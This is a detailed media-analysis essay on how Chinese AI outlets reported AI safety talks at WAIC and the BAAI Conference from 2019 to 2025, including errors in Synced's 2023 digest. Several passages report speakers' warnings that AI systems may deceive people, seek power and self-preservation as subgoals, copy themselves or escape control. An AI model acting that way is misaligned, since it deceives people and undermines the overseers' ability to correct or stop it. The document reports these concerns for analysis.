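# How Synced, QbitAI and Xinzhiyuan reported AI safety talks at WAIC and the BAAI Conference, 2019 to 2025

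## The three outlets, the two conferences and the surviving record

Synced (机器之心), QbitAI (量子位) and Xinzhiyuan (新智元) are Chinese media outlets that report on artificial intelligence. They publish mainly on WeChat, which most Chinese people use for messages and many use for news. They cover talks by well-known researchers at two annual conferences, the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai and the BAAI Conference (智源大会), which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence runs. Between 2019 and 2025, both conferences included talks on AI safety, which is work to prevent harm from AI systems. Part of that work is alignment, which means trying to make a system pursue the goals and values its developers or users intend.

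An outlet can publish an AI safety talk in full, summarise it, mention it in passing or skip it. It is hard to establish which of these the three outlets did, because WeChat articles can be difficult to find a few years later.

### The outlets and their income

*The WeChat AI Field Guide*, which the English-language newsletter ChinaTalk wrote for readers outside China, recommends all three outlets for headlines. For original reporting it recommends others, including the business publication 36Kr and the technology magazine GeekPark.

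Xinzhiyuan, called AI Era in English, was founded in 2015 by Yang Jing, then a researcher at the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, a body affiliated with the Ministry of Civil Affairs. ChinaTalk describes its feed as a mix of repackaged Western technology stories and accessible explanations of new research, with little original reporting. Synced, also known as Jiqizhixin, started the same year and follows machine-learning research much more closely than general technology publications do. It keeps a directory of AI models and runs an English site. QbitAI, or Liangziwei, is a startup with a large following in China's AI community. Its articles are fairly easy to read and track popular trends. ChinaTalk gives no founding date for it. The two QbitAI articles that ChinaTalk's guide recommends, on AI-assisted coding in Beijing's Haidian district and on the technology behind the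 app Xiaohongshu, suggest an interest in Chinese subjects as well as foreign news.

Ownership is the least documented part of these profiles. ChinaTalk names no owner or investor for any of the three outlets and gives no revenue figures. An agenda on the event-listing site Huodongxing lists Zhao Yunfeng as Synced's founder and chief executive but does not identify its shareholders.

The best guide to the outlets' income is how WeChat publishers earn money in general. Columbia Journalism Review (2017) described accounts that sold banner adverts, wrote advertorials for brands, collected tips from readers and put purchase buttons in their articles. One of the top-earning accounts, which had a mass audience, charged $75,235 for a banner. That figure shows what was possible on the platform in 2017, but it is not an estimate of what a specialist AI outlet earned.

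Synced's work with WAIC is easier to document. According to Nanjing University's *NJU faculty members Long Xiaoxiao and Fu Zhaoyou receive "Rising Stars" prizes* (2025), Synced organised the 2025 WAIC Yunfan Award, a prize for young AI researchers, with the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the Global AI Academic Alliance. The Huodongxing agenda covers an earlier session that included the same award. The agenda is undated, but the session can't have been before 2020, when the prize began. It lists an opening welcome from a deputy secretary-general of the Shanghai government and a four-minute slot for Zhao to present a report on open-source AI.

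In its report on the 2021 edition, the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2021) named Synced, 36Kr, Sina Tech and EqualOcean (亿欧) among the trade media that ran in-depth columns on the event. Together, the trade media set up more than 20 special sections and published 992 articles.

None of these documents mentions a fee. But Synced helped run part of WAIC, which matters to readers of its coverage because a partner has some interest in the event looking successful and may also get better access to speakers. Only the articles could show whether either of these affected what Synced wrote about safety.

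The one similar claim about Xinzhiyuan comes from ChinaTalk's guide, which credits the outlet with hosting the "inaugural" World AI Conference in 2016. Shanghai's conference began in 2018, so the guide is probably describing a different event with the same or a similar name. The claim is therefore poor evidence of a partnership with the Shanghai organisers. It remains unclear what paid or partner work QbitAI and Xinzhiyuan did for either conference.

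### How an official account works

An official account (公众号) is a WeChat channel where a person or organisation publishes articles to subscribers. ChinaTalk compares the system to Substack, the newsletter platform. Anyone can open an account, and ministries, companies, state media and independent outlets all use them. New articles appear in subscribers' feeds, and readers share them with friends.

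This works well on the day of publication, but it makes articles hard to find later. Someone who does not already follow the account has no feed to scroll back through. Nor can they guess the web address of, say, a Xinzhiyuan article on a particular talk, because the address consists mostly of codes for the account and the message, with no headline, date or outlet name.

Articles can also disappear through censorship. Columbia Journalism Review described automated censorship that went well beyond keyword matching, and interviewed Qiao Mu, a media scholar who had had 18 accounts censored. Writers could also lose money, because Tencent, which owns WeChat, held readers' tips for seven days and returned them if censors removed the article in that time. Qiao was a political dissident, and a lecture on machine learning is a much less likely target. But every account had an incentive to avoid trouble,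 and a safety talk that touched on governments or military uses might well have carried a higher risk of censorship.

The same article explains why so much of WeChat consists of translation and summary. Chinese rules required reporters to hold a licence, which only those at state-credentialed traditional media could get. Internet media could technically aggregate news but not report it, although in practice they worked in a grey zone. A conference talk suits such a publisher because the speaker supplies the material and the outlet only has to transcribe, translate or condense it. There was plainly demand for this kind of content. *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024) says that several Chinese outlets quickly translate and analyse interviews with figures such as Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

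When an original becomes hard to find, a repost may still be available. Reposts vary a good deal in how much they preserve:

- A university may copy an article in full and credit the account. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) opens with a line naming the official account from which it came.
- A commercial copying site may keep the text but blur its origin. Redian新闻's *How Does Chinese Media Write About AI?* carries only the generic label "official-account news" (公众号新闻) under its headline, and the reader learns from an advert at the foot that the article belongs to the magazine Sixth Tone. The site disclaims responsibility for accuracy and invites rights holders to get in touch about articles they do not want there, so even the copy may not last.
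- An aggregator may keep only a few lines. traeai's *第八届智源大会即将在6月12日-13日正式开启* (2026) reduces a WeChat notice about the 2026 BAAI Conference to a one-sentence summary and three short points, with a link to the original.

Only a copy that names its source can support a claim about what Synced, QbitAI or Xinzhiyuan published. Even a text that looks complete may have been altered. ChinaTalk contributor Zilan Qian compared one of her articles with the Chinese translation that 36Kr published. The translation omitted her comparison of American and Chinese regulation, her analysis of the Chinese government's motives and a discussion of national security. It also changed "Great Firewall", the nickname for China's internet controls, to "Great Wall". Qian attributed the cuts partly to political sensitivity and partly to length. Her example concerns only 36Kr, but it is worth comparing any translated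 speech on WeChat with a recording.

### The two conferences

WAIC is the larger event and is as much a trade fair as a conference. Its first edition ran from 17 to 19 September 2018 on Shanghai's West Bund (Fujian University of Technology, *2018 世界人工智能大会部分嘉宾演讲内容整理分享*, 2018). It drew 72,000 guests from more than 40 countries, according to China Daily (2025). The World Artificial Intelligence Conference's *Super AI Leader Award* (2025), a leaflet for one of the conference's prizes, lists its committee as host and DLG Exhibitions & Event, a Shanghai events company, as organiser.

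The BAAI Conference is more academic. Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019) reported on the two-day meeting that opened in Beijing on 31 October 2019. BAAI, a research institute that the city government supports, was then about a year old and billed the conference as an AI event for insiders. More than 1,500 researchers attended. This was almost certainly the first edition, since the traeai notice lists the June 2026 conference as the eighth.

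At both conferences a safety talk could take place on the main stage or in a side room, and the main stage drew a much larger audience. WAIC in 2021 had an opening ceremony, two plenary sessions, 11 theme forums and nearly 100 other forums. The organisers counted about 72.8 million online views for the opening. Their list of the ten most popular sessions included the forum on AI governance, which had roughly 1.5 million views if the figures in their report follow the same order as the session names. An outlet that covered only the opening could have missed most of what speakers said about risk.

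Beijing's 2019 programme had a similar split. Vice-minister of science and technology Li Meng told the opening session that strong AI, roughly AI with general human-like abilities, was still fairly distant, and warned against the fear caused by expecting it too soon. One of nine specialist forums was on "AI ethics, safety and governance". Reports on the opening session and on that forum might have given readers quite different impressions of how seriously the conference took the subject.

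Partners run many of the smaller forums at WAIC. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Putuo advances AI frontiers at World AI Conference* (2025) describes one on mathematics and AI, which Shanghai's Putuo district ran with the workplace-software company Feishu alongside the main event. Two mathematics laboratories that Feishu co-founded launched in Putuo on the same occasion. Partners at such forums have their own news to announce, so they may influence a write-up as much as the conference does.

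However, a session's rank does not always indicate its host. In 2025 the China AI Safety and Development Association hosted WAIC's first plenary focused on AI safety, according to the *Special Edition* of the newsletter AI Safety in China. Scientists also met on the sidelines of WAIC that summer for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which had separate hosts. A report that a famous researcher "spoke in Shanghai" could refer to any of these settings, so an article counts as WAIC coverage only when it names the session.

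### Two meanings of 安全

Chinese has one common word, 安全, for both "safety" and "security". It appears in the terms for cybersecurity (网络安全) and national security (国家安全), and in the usual translation of "AI safety", AI安全. A headline with AI安全 may therefore be about a model that escapes human control, or about hackers who steal a model's data.

The translation of 安全 changes the meaning of the Tsinghua repost's headline, in which Bengio and the computer scientists Andrew Yao (姚期智) and Zhang Yaqin call AI安全 a "global public good" on which countries must cooperate without delay. If it means "security", the three seem to want countries to defend AI systems jointly against attack, which would be a striking thing to ask of rival powers but concerns a fairly conventional kind of risk. The article itself is about a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Venice, which made the much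 larger claim that misuse of AI systems or loss of control over them could be catastrophic for all of humanity, and that the science needed to control advanced AI does not yet exist. "Safety" is therefore clearly the better translation.

The article even gives two Chinese names for the Safe AI Forum, one of the meeting's hosts. The body uses AI安全国际论坛, "international forum on AI safety". The credit line uses AI国际安全论坛, which reverses two of the words and reads more naturally as a forum on AI and international security.

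Context usually resolves the ambiguity, but not always. Huanqiu (2025), reporting on the Shanghai meeting of the same dialogues, described a risk that advanced systems might escape human control or that criminals might exploit them. The second danger concerns both safety and security. For a tally of headlines, AI安全 in a title is therefore a reason to open the article, but by itself it is weak evidence that an outlet covered alignment or loss of control.

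### What survives

A transcript presents the full words of a talk, in the original language or in translation. A digest summarises the talk and quotes parts of it. An event report covers a session or a whole conference and may give each speaker a sentence. These three kinds of article can be hard to tell apart. For example, Fujian University of Technology's compilation from WAIC 2018 includes a speech by Alibaba's Jack Ma that looks like a transcript, because it even has his greeting to the city's leaders. But the heading describes the text as only the "main content" of the speech, so an editor may have made cuts.

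Searches for coverage of the 2023 BAAI Conference and WAIC 2025 found only one article from any of the three outlets, *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023), a digest on Synced's English site.

| Outlet | Event | Date of article | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synced, English site | BAAI Conference 2023 | 2023 | Digest |
| Synced, in Chinese | BAAI Conference 2023 | None found | – |
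| QbitAI | BAAI Conference 2023 | None found | – |
| Xinzhiyuan | BAAI Conference 2023 | None found | – |
| Synced | WAIC 2025 | None found | – |
| QbitAI | WAIC 2025 | None found | – |
| Xinzhiyuan | WAIC 2025 | None found | – |

"None found" means only that a search found no coverage, and the outlets may still have published some. We have no searches to draw on for the other editions, including all those from 2019 to 2022 and in 2024. We know Synced was active in at least one of those years because the WAIC organisers named it in their 2021 report. They counted 5,580 items about the conference on WeChat official accounts that year, but didn't say how many came from Synced or how many were about safety.

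The only article found is one that Synced wrote in English for different readers from its WeChat subscribers. Synced may therefore have chosen different passages or speakers than it would have for those subscribers.

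## Published texts of the 2023 BAAI talks by Altman and Hinton

The 2023 BAAI Conference took place on 9 and 10 June in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. More than 200 AI scholars and practitioners took part, some online, according to China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference*. A vice-minister of science and technology and a deputy mayor of Beijing spoke at the opening. Speakers on 9 June included Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI.

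A forum on AI safety and alignment ran all day on the Saturday. LongPort's *2023 Beijing Intelligence Conference* (2023), a machine-translated preview on an investing platform, lists the programme. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, opened the forum by video. Stuart Russell of Berkeley held a dialogue with Andrew Yao, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had recently left Google, gave the closing talk, "Two Paths to Intelligence", at 4.40 pm. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and Brian Christian, whose book on alignment was coming out in Chinese, were also on the programme.

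### Altman's two proposals

Altman began by saying that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might surpass human experts in nearly every field within ten years, and could eventually produce more than some of the largest companies. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Global Times' *Top scientists call for closer global cooperation in countering AI risks* (2023) has the fullest account of this part of the speech. Altman thought such systems could raise living standards everywhere, provided that countries managed the risk together. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, as a precedent. He acknowledged that great powers have their differences, but said they had found ways to cooperate even in the hardest times.

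Altman then proposed that countries agree on international norms and standards through a process that includes all of them, and apply the same guardrails everywhere. He also proposed that they cooperate to build trust, in a verifiable way, that everyone is developing powerful systems safely. This second proposal is harder because, although nuclear inspectors can measure uranium, there was no agreed way in 2023 to check how a rival trains a model. Altman admitted that the plan was ambitious and suggested starting with scientists, who could share technical advances in safety without giving up their intellectual property.

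On the technical side, he pointed to OpenAI's alignment research, which he credited with making GPT-4's answers fit human values better. He also recommended work on scalable oversight, which uses AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems. A model may soon do work too long or complicated for a person to check unaided, so the person uses a second model to look for mistakes. This works only if the second model is reliable, and much of the research in the field is about establishing that. Synced covered scalable oversight in one sentence and did not mention this difficulty.

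### Hinton's two paths

Hinton had given a lecture with the same title in Cambridge on 25 May. The university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) published an abstract that explains his reasoning step by step (*Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, 2023). He may have changed some of that reasoning for the Beijing talk two weeks later.

In an ordinary computer the software is separate from the hardware, so the same program gives the same result on any machine, but this takes a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing. Hinton's first path gives up that separation. A computer that learns could run on low-power analogue hardware and exploit the quirks of its own circuits, but it would need a learning method that works without an exact model of them. In his Beijing talk he described one such method, the Forward-Forward algorithm, as an alternative to backpropagation, the standard way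 to train neural networks. He calls this path "mortal computation" because the knowledge is lost when the hardware fails. A new machine can learn by imitating an old one's outputs, but only slowly.

On the second path, which is digital, many copies of one model can run on different machines and train on different data. They pool what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights, the numbers in which a network stores its knowledge. Backpropagation also scales much better than any method yet found for analogue hardware. Hinton concluded that large digital systems are probably far better than brains at acquiring knowledge, and may soon be much more intelligent than people.

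Hinton told the Beijing conference that superintelligence might arrive much sooner than he used to think, and that bad actors would want it for political manipulation and for winning wars. He worried most that such systems would become extremely good at deceiving people. Someone who wanted to invade a building in Washington would not have to go there, he said, if they could convince other people that invading it would save democracy. This matters to the argument because a machine that has no body and can only talk can still do much harm through the people it persuades. Hinton said he could see no way to prevent this.

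Hinton said people have one fairly small advantage, which is that they built these systems. Because the systems did not evolve, they may lack the aggressive, competitive goals of hominids. He said it might also be possible to give them ethical principles. But he was still nervous, because he knew of no case in which a less intelligent thing controlled a much more intelligent one.

Synced reported that mortal computation saves energy and that Hinton expected superintelligence soon, but it omitted a main reason for his expectation, which was that digital copies can pool their knowledge. Without that reason, mortal computation looks like his plan for the future of AI, whereas the Cambridge abstract treats it as the weaker alternative to digital computation.

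### Wrong words in Synced's digest

Synced published its English digest on 21 June 2023. No full transcript of Altman's or Hinton's Beijing talk has turned up to compare it with, but other outlets quoted or closely paraphrased several of the same passages of Altman's speech. The most useful reports are Zheng's *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman calls on China to help shape AI safety*, published by Bloomberg on the day of the speech, and two later articles, MLex's *OpenAI CEO calls for China contribution in global cooperation on AI regulation* (2023) and Science and Technology Daily's *AI Regulation Needs Global Commitment* (2023).

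| Passage | Synced | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Altman on where to start | "API governance" | "AGI governance" (MLex) |
| Altman's first proposal | "uniform guidelines for API usage" | "uniform guardrails in place for the use of AGI" (Science and Technology Daily) |
| Altman's second proposal | "safe development of powerful API systems" | "safe development of increasingly powerful AI systems" (Global Times) |
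| Altman on China | "some of the best AI systems in the world" | "some of the best AI talent in the world" (Zheng) |
| Altman on the technical problem | "the difficulty in solving many different AI systems" | "the difficulties in solving alignment for advanced AI systems" (Zheng) |
| Hinton on bad actors | "manipulating electrodes" | None found |

Altman proposed common limits on a technology that he thought might be dangerous. Synced's wording refers instead to an API, or application programming interface, which is a channel through which one program sends requests to another. Developers use OpenAI's API to build its models into their own products. Taken literally, Synced's wording means that Altman wanted every country to have the same rules for access to services like his. That would have been a notable offer in Beijing, since ChatGPT was not available in China.

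An attentive reader could have worked this out, because a few lines before "API governance", Synced quoted Altman as calling "AGI safety" one of the most important areas for common ground. But the mistaken "API" appears four times, including once in each of the two proposals and once in "API safety", so someone who went straight to the policy ideas would have found it in all of them.

The garbled remark about China is more misleading. In Zheng's version, Altman argued that alignment is very hard and needs the best minds in the world, many of whom are in China. Synced's version turns the Chinese talent into Chinese systems, and its second half makes no sense. A reader could think that Altman had praised China's models, and would not learn why he wanted Chinese researchers involved. The passage omits the word "alignment", although Synced used it elsewhere in its account of the speech.

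"Electrodes" is almost certainly a mistake for "electorates". Hinton goes on to mention people already using AI for this purpose in the United States and for winning wars, and his next example is the invasion of a building in Washington. A reader who didn't notice the mistake might think of brain implants or laboratory equipment, and so miss the first step in his argument, from political manipulation to mass deception.

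Automatic transcription could explain all of these mistakes. "AGI" and "API" sound alike, as do "electorates" and "electrodes", and "given the difficulties" could easily become "gives them the difficulty". Live captions from the same conference contain many similar errors. PingWest's *图灵奖得主杨立昆在北京智源大会上分享对人工智能未来的看法* (2023), which reproduces the captions for LeCun's and Tegmark's talks, has "Chet, JVT, and JVT4" for ChatGPT and GPT-4, and "Yasir Benjo" for Yoshua Bengio. Global Times's quotations from Altman also include a strange sentence, "The potential upside here isn't one."

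Synced seems to have used those captions, or a text made from them, for at least one speaker. Both Synced and PingWest quote LeCun as warning that language models "could use toxic content", where "produce" would be the natural verb. However, the captions for LeCun and Tegmark have "AGI" right, so they do not explain "API". The muddle over talent might also have come from translating an interpreter's Chinese version back into English. Nobody seems to have checked the text closely before publication, since the paragraph on deception and the summary of Altman's question-and-answer session each appear twice in a row.

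### What Synced kept and what it cut

The digest begins with short notes on five speakers, including Tegmark and Russell, followed by longer sections on LeCun, Altman and Hinton. The rest of the article is about BAAI. LeCun may come before Altman and Hinton only because he spoke first, so word counts are a better guide to emphasis. By a rough count, LeCun has just over 600 words, Altman and Hinton about 550 each, Tegmark about 175 and Russell about 60. BAAI's own model releases have about 700.

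Synced gave most of its section on LeCun to his doubts about current AI, which he said makes stupid mistakes, cannot plan and has no knowledge of the physical world. The captions on PingWest show that these doubts were also the basis of his view on safety. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and the errors are independent, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is still correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. When *e* is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens has about a 37% chance of staying correct. LeCun concluded that such models are inherently uncontrollable and predicted that people would abandon them within five years. The weak point is the assumption of independence, because a model can sometimes correct its earlier mistakes.

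His alternative was a system that plans its actions to minimise a set of costs. Engineers would build some of these costs in permanently, including safety limits. He thought it quite feasible to design costs that match human values. In the question session he said that the existential risks were real but that careful engineering could deal with them. He said nobody could yet explain how to make superintelligence safe because nobody had a design for it, just as an engineer in 1930 could not have explained how to make a turbojet safe. Tegmark worried that companies might build something very powerful without understanding it before such a design exists, and the turbojet comparison doesn't really answer that.

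Synced's digest left out the question session but kept LeCun's claim that people could control his proposed systems. According to the captions, LeCun wanted the systems to be "subservient to humans and safe", which the digest softened to "helpful and safe for humans". A helpful system could still refuse an order, so the change removes the reference to control.

The cuts to Tegmark's talk are much larger. He began the talk, "Keep AI under control", by arguing that other species had died out because more intelligent humans wanted their resources, and that people could lose control in the same way. If AI learned to do AI research, he said, each new version might take a week or a day to build instead of a year. He argued that once governments accepted that uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, they would see that they were in a "suicide race" and have a reason to cooperate.

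Most of the talk was about how to keep control of AI. Tegmark wanted researchers to work out what happens inside a trained network, work known as mechanistic interpretability. He set three levels of ambition: to judge how far to trust a system, to make it more trustworthy, and to extract what it has learned and rebuild it in a form that people can prove is safe. A superintelligent system could write the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. He also defended the open letter calling for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and compared it to the approval process for new medicines.

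Synced reported the interpretability research and Tegmark's optimism about it. It left out extinction, the race and the pause. What it reported is accurate, but it reads like a talk on a promising research field, and a reader would not know why Tegmark considered the work urgent. The digest gives Russell three sentences, on AI's potential to improve life or destroy civilisation and on the need for regulation. It mentions Yao only in a list of Turing Award winners and omits his dialogue with Russell.

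Synced included frightening material. It quoted Hinton at length on deception and loss of control, and separately quoted Altman's call for cooperation on AGI safety. Its choices seem to reflect an editor's preference for famous names and technical content.

BAAI's presence in the article is harder to explain by news judgement. The section on its releases covers the Aquila language models, the FlagEval testing platform and a set of vision models, and includes several phrases typical of a press release, such as "Six Internationally Leading Technological Breakthroughs". The article ends with praise for BAAI's conference and its societies for researchers, including a sentence in which BAAI "is proud" to support practitioners. The article has no named author or sponsor. BAAI probably supplied some of the wording, but there is no evidence that it paid for the article.

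We have no Chinese article on these talks from any of the three outlets, so we don't know what headlines they used or how they translated "alignment" and "control". For QbitAI, "none found" means that nobody searched for one.

### How other outlets reported the conference

The business news site Wallstreetcn covered the dialogue that Synced omitted. According to its *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023), which survives in a machine translation, Yao argued that people had to solve their own problems before they could control AI. He said they should not assume that machines are fair. A machine might try to change people's behaviour, or its owner might hide an intention to do so inside a complicated program. He called for an agreed system of governance before anyone builds AGI or an arms race begins.

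Russell was concerned that nobody can connect the behaviour of a large language model with what happens inside it, whereas engineers can explain how an aircraft's shape and engines keep it in the air. He added that technology companies had nevertheless said they would keep building more powerful systems whatever the risks, and warned that people might lose control of their future as gorillas lost control of theirs to humans. Wallstreetcn's report is short, but it includes arguments from both men, and its headline is about machines that manipulate people. The translation calls the subject of the forum "AI security and alignment", another example of the ambiguity of 安全, which can mean "safety" or "security".

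PingWest, a Chinese technology site, published far more of the Friday talks than Synced did, but few readers can have noticed. The headline names only LeCun, and the text below it starts with a Chinese summary of his talk, which a note credits to ChatGPT. The summary omits LeCun's remarks on safety and does not mention Tegmark, whose argument about extinction appears thousands of words later in unedited English.

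Foreign reports concentrated on Altman and diplomacy. Zheng opened with Altman's view that China should play a key role in shaping AI guardrails, and placed the speech in the context of US-China technological rivalry. She also reported his plan for OpenAI to open-source more of its models, which Synced left out. Caixin Global's *OpenAI's CEO Calls on China to Help Shape AI Safety Guidelines* (2023) was the same Bloomberg story, so it is not an independent judgement of what mattered. In South Korea, Asia Business Daily's *'ChatGPT' Altman* drew on the Wall Street Journal and other foreign media and led with US-China cooperation. It also included the point that advanced systems are difficult to align.

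Chinese state media also emphasised cooperation. Science and Technology Daily began by calling for AI that is safe, controllable and "aligned with human intentions and values". It quoted BAAI's director, Huang Tiejun, who thought that regulating AI would be difficult but possible, because people are also "unpredictable intelligent systems" and laws can govern them. In Synced's digest, Huang only presents BAAI's models and argues for open source. Global Times reported Altman's comparison with the nuclear watchdog, which Synced had cut, and Tegmark's praise for China's growing influence. It put them alongside criticism of American chip sanctions and did not mention alignment.

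## Event reports of safety sessions, 2019 to 2025

Searches so far have found only one article on a safety talk from any of the three outlets, Synced's 2023 digest, but they have covered only some of the events. For the other years, there are records of what speakers said, and reports by other outlets that show how journalists presented the same material.

| Event | Session | Articles by the three outlets |
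|---|---|---|
| WAIC 2019 | Debate between Elon Musk and Jack Ma | None found |
| WAIC 2019 | Dialogue on AI security | Not searched |
| BAAI Conference 2019 | Forum on ethics, safety and governance | Not searched |
| BAAI Conference 2020 | Ethics forum and closing session on safety | None found |
| BAAI Conference 2021 and 2022 | Any safety session | Not searched |
| WAIC 2024 | Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum | Not searched |
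| BAAI Conference 2024 | Any safety forum | None found |
| BAAI Conference 2025 | Any safety forum | Not searched |
| WAIC 2025 | Geoffrey Hinton's speech and the safety forums | None found |

Here too, "none found" does not mean that an outlet ignored a session.

### Musk and Ma in Shanghai, 2019

The second WAIC opened on 29 August 2019 with a 45-minute discussion between Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, and Jack Ma, then chairman of Alibaba. According to the state broadcaster CGTN (2019), Chinese media and internet users called it the "clash between the two Mas" because Musk's name in Chinese is Masike.

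*Jack Ma and Elon Musk talk AI in Shanghai* (He and He, 2019), published in China Daily, gives the main statements. Musk said that people underestimate AI because they imagine "a smart human", whereas he expected it to become vastly smarter. Musk also said that technology was changing faster than people could understand it. This was a warning about control, but in his remarks on AI in China Daily, Musk did not explain how a very intelligent machine would do harm.

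Ma did not think AI was a threat. He argued that 99.99% of people's predictions about the future had been wrong, but that argument applies equally to his own prediction. He also argued that computers could never surpass human intelligence because humans make them. According to CGTN, he said he had seen people make computers but had never seen a computer make a human being. However, engineers had already built programs that could beat them at chess and Go, so a machine can outperform its makers at a task.

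News outlets reported different parts of this exchange. A Press Trust of India story, which survives as Udayavani's *Jack Ma takes on Elon Musk over future of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), opened with Musk's reply, "famous last words", to the claim that AI was no threat. China Daily's passage on AI leaves out this reply and presents each man's views separately, so readers don't see Musk challenging Ma. In *AI face-off*, in the South China Morning Post, Dai (2019) put Musk's worry about machine control in the headline but gave much space to Ma's forecast of a 12-hour working week. She also noted that the two men answered prepared questions from Chinese internet users.

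Reports on a celebrity debate that also covered Mars and education are a poor measure of an outlet's interest in safety. Reports on the AI security dialogue at the same conference would be a better measure, but nobody has looked for any from the three outlets.

### Safety at the BAAI Conference

Safety had a small place on the Beijing conference's programme from 2019. The 2020 conference ran online from 21 to 24 June, with more than 100 experts and 19 forums. One forum was on AI ethics and governance, and a closing session covered AI safety, privacy and interpretability, according to Meituan Technology Team's *2020 Beijing Zhiyuan AI Conference*. That post survives only as an aggregator's automatic summary, which lists no speakers or arguments for either session. Because "safety" appears next to "privacy", it may well translate 安全 in the sense of "security".

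The 2020 programme also included five winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. One of them was Judea Pearl, whose field, causal inference, had a plenary discussion. A reporter with room for two or three talks could have filled an article with laureates without mentioning the closing session. The conference's reputation encouraged that approach. China Policy notes that the conference is nicknamed the "AI Spring Festival Gala", after the television variety show that much of China watches at the lunar new year.

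By 2023, when Altman and Hinton spoke, risk and ethics had become a particular focus of the BAAI Conference. It is unclear whether that lasted. A search for a safety forum at the 2024 conference found no programme or report, and a broader search for QbitAI's coverage of safety forums at the conference also found nothing.

### Concordia AI's forum at WAIC, 2024

The record is much better for the Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum, held in Shanghai on 5 July 2024. The forum concerned the most capable AI models and had 26 speakers and panellists, not counting moderators. Its organiser, Concordia AI, works on AI safety and publishes the newsletter AI Safety in China. The detailed account of the forum comes from Concordia, which naturally wanted the event to look worthwhile, but it also put videos of the speeches on YouTube, so anyone can check its summary.

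The speakers on safety research broadly agreed that existing methods could not make advanced AI safe. Yoshua Bengio presented the interim version of an international scientific report and described the shortcomings of current techniques. He wanted governments to set risk thresholds and build early-warning systems. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that alignment methods break easily under adversarial attack, where inputs are designed to make a model misbehave. She described research on activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity as it runs. In the longer term she wanted systems with provable safety guarantees.

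A panel then discussed what might go wrong. Yang Yaodong of Peking University worried about systems that copy and improve themselves without human help. Song wanted researchers to detect early when agents (AI systems that complete tasks on their own) derive dangerous subgoals, such as seeking power, from the goals people gave them. Zhang Zhuosheng of Shanghai Jiao Tong University thought researchers should look for harmful behaviour inside the model itself.

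The speakers disagreed about how much effort should go into safety. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu, suggested devoting 10% of AI research and development to it. Ji Weidong of Shanghai Jiao Tong University supported one third. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, proposed a "45-degree law", under which capability and safety should rise together, following the diagonal on a graph of one against the other. His colleague Wang Yingchun described this as a ratio of roughly one to one.

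The law is hard to apply because capability and safety have no common unit. Qiao Yu, from the same laboratory, told another panel that understanding of the risks of large models was still limited and that assessment needed more rigorous methods. If he was right, a developer could not know whether its model was on the diagonal.

Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advised testers to test whole systems as well as the models inside them, and to measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do. A chatbot that repeats instructions anyone can find through a web search adds little risk. Wei Kai of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated research institute, presented a safety benchmark and argued that independent testers could lower costs for the whole industry.

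Zhang Linghan, a law professor, criticised regulation that sorts AI by level of risk. She said China was following a values-based strategy that separates immediate risks from uncertain future ones. She called China a "leading follower" whose laws must both help the technology develop and assign responsibility for harm.

Speakers disagreed more about international cooperation. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace doubted that national leaders could agree on AI safety soon. He preferred "safety in parallel", in which American and Chinese experts first exchange good practice, which might make a later agreement possible. Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed a framework convention, in which countries would accept general principles first and negotiate detailed protocols afterwards. He also warned that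 people were probably underestimating how fast AI was advancing. If so, Sheehan's approach might take too long, though a treaty could take even longer. Altman's 2023 suggestion that scientists should start by sharing safety advances was closer to Sheehan's position.

This was one of many sessions on related subjects. SHINE's *Forum highlights challenges and solutions for global AI governance* reported ten ethics and governance forums at WAIC 2024, while Concordia counted 15 on safety and governance. They also competed with the opening ceremony, where Premier Li Qiang spoke and Shanghai's party secretary announced a declaration on AI governance.

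### Hinton's speech at WAIC, 2025

Concordia AI held another AI Safety and Governance Forum at the 2025 conference. Its *AI Safety in China* mentions the forum but gives no speakers or topics, and refers readers to a short Chinese summary on Concordia's WeChat account. *AI Safety in China* also lists a forum on "frontier and agentic" AI safety at WAIC 2026, so the series has continued.

Hinton's keynote on 26 July 2025, "Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?", attracted far more attention. *WAIC2025：AI加速重构产业生态* (Song and Chen, 2025), a report for China Electronics News, began with his history of two traditions in the field. One held that intelligence consists of reasoning with symbols, and the other that it comes from learning in networks like the brain's.

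The Shanghai business outlet Yicai concentrated on Hinton's warning. *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* (Jin and Qian, 2025) reported his argument that an ordinary agent will want to achieve the goals people assign to it, and will also want to survive, since it cannot finish a task if someone switches it off. It will also want more control, because control makes most goals easier to reach. None of this requires malice, or even a badly chosen goal. Dawn Song had raised the same concern about subgoals in 2024.

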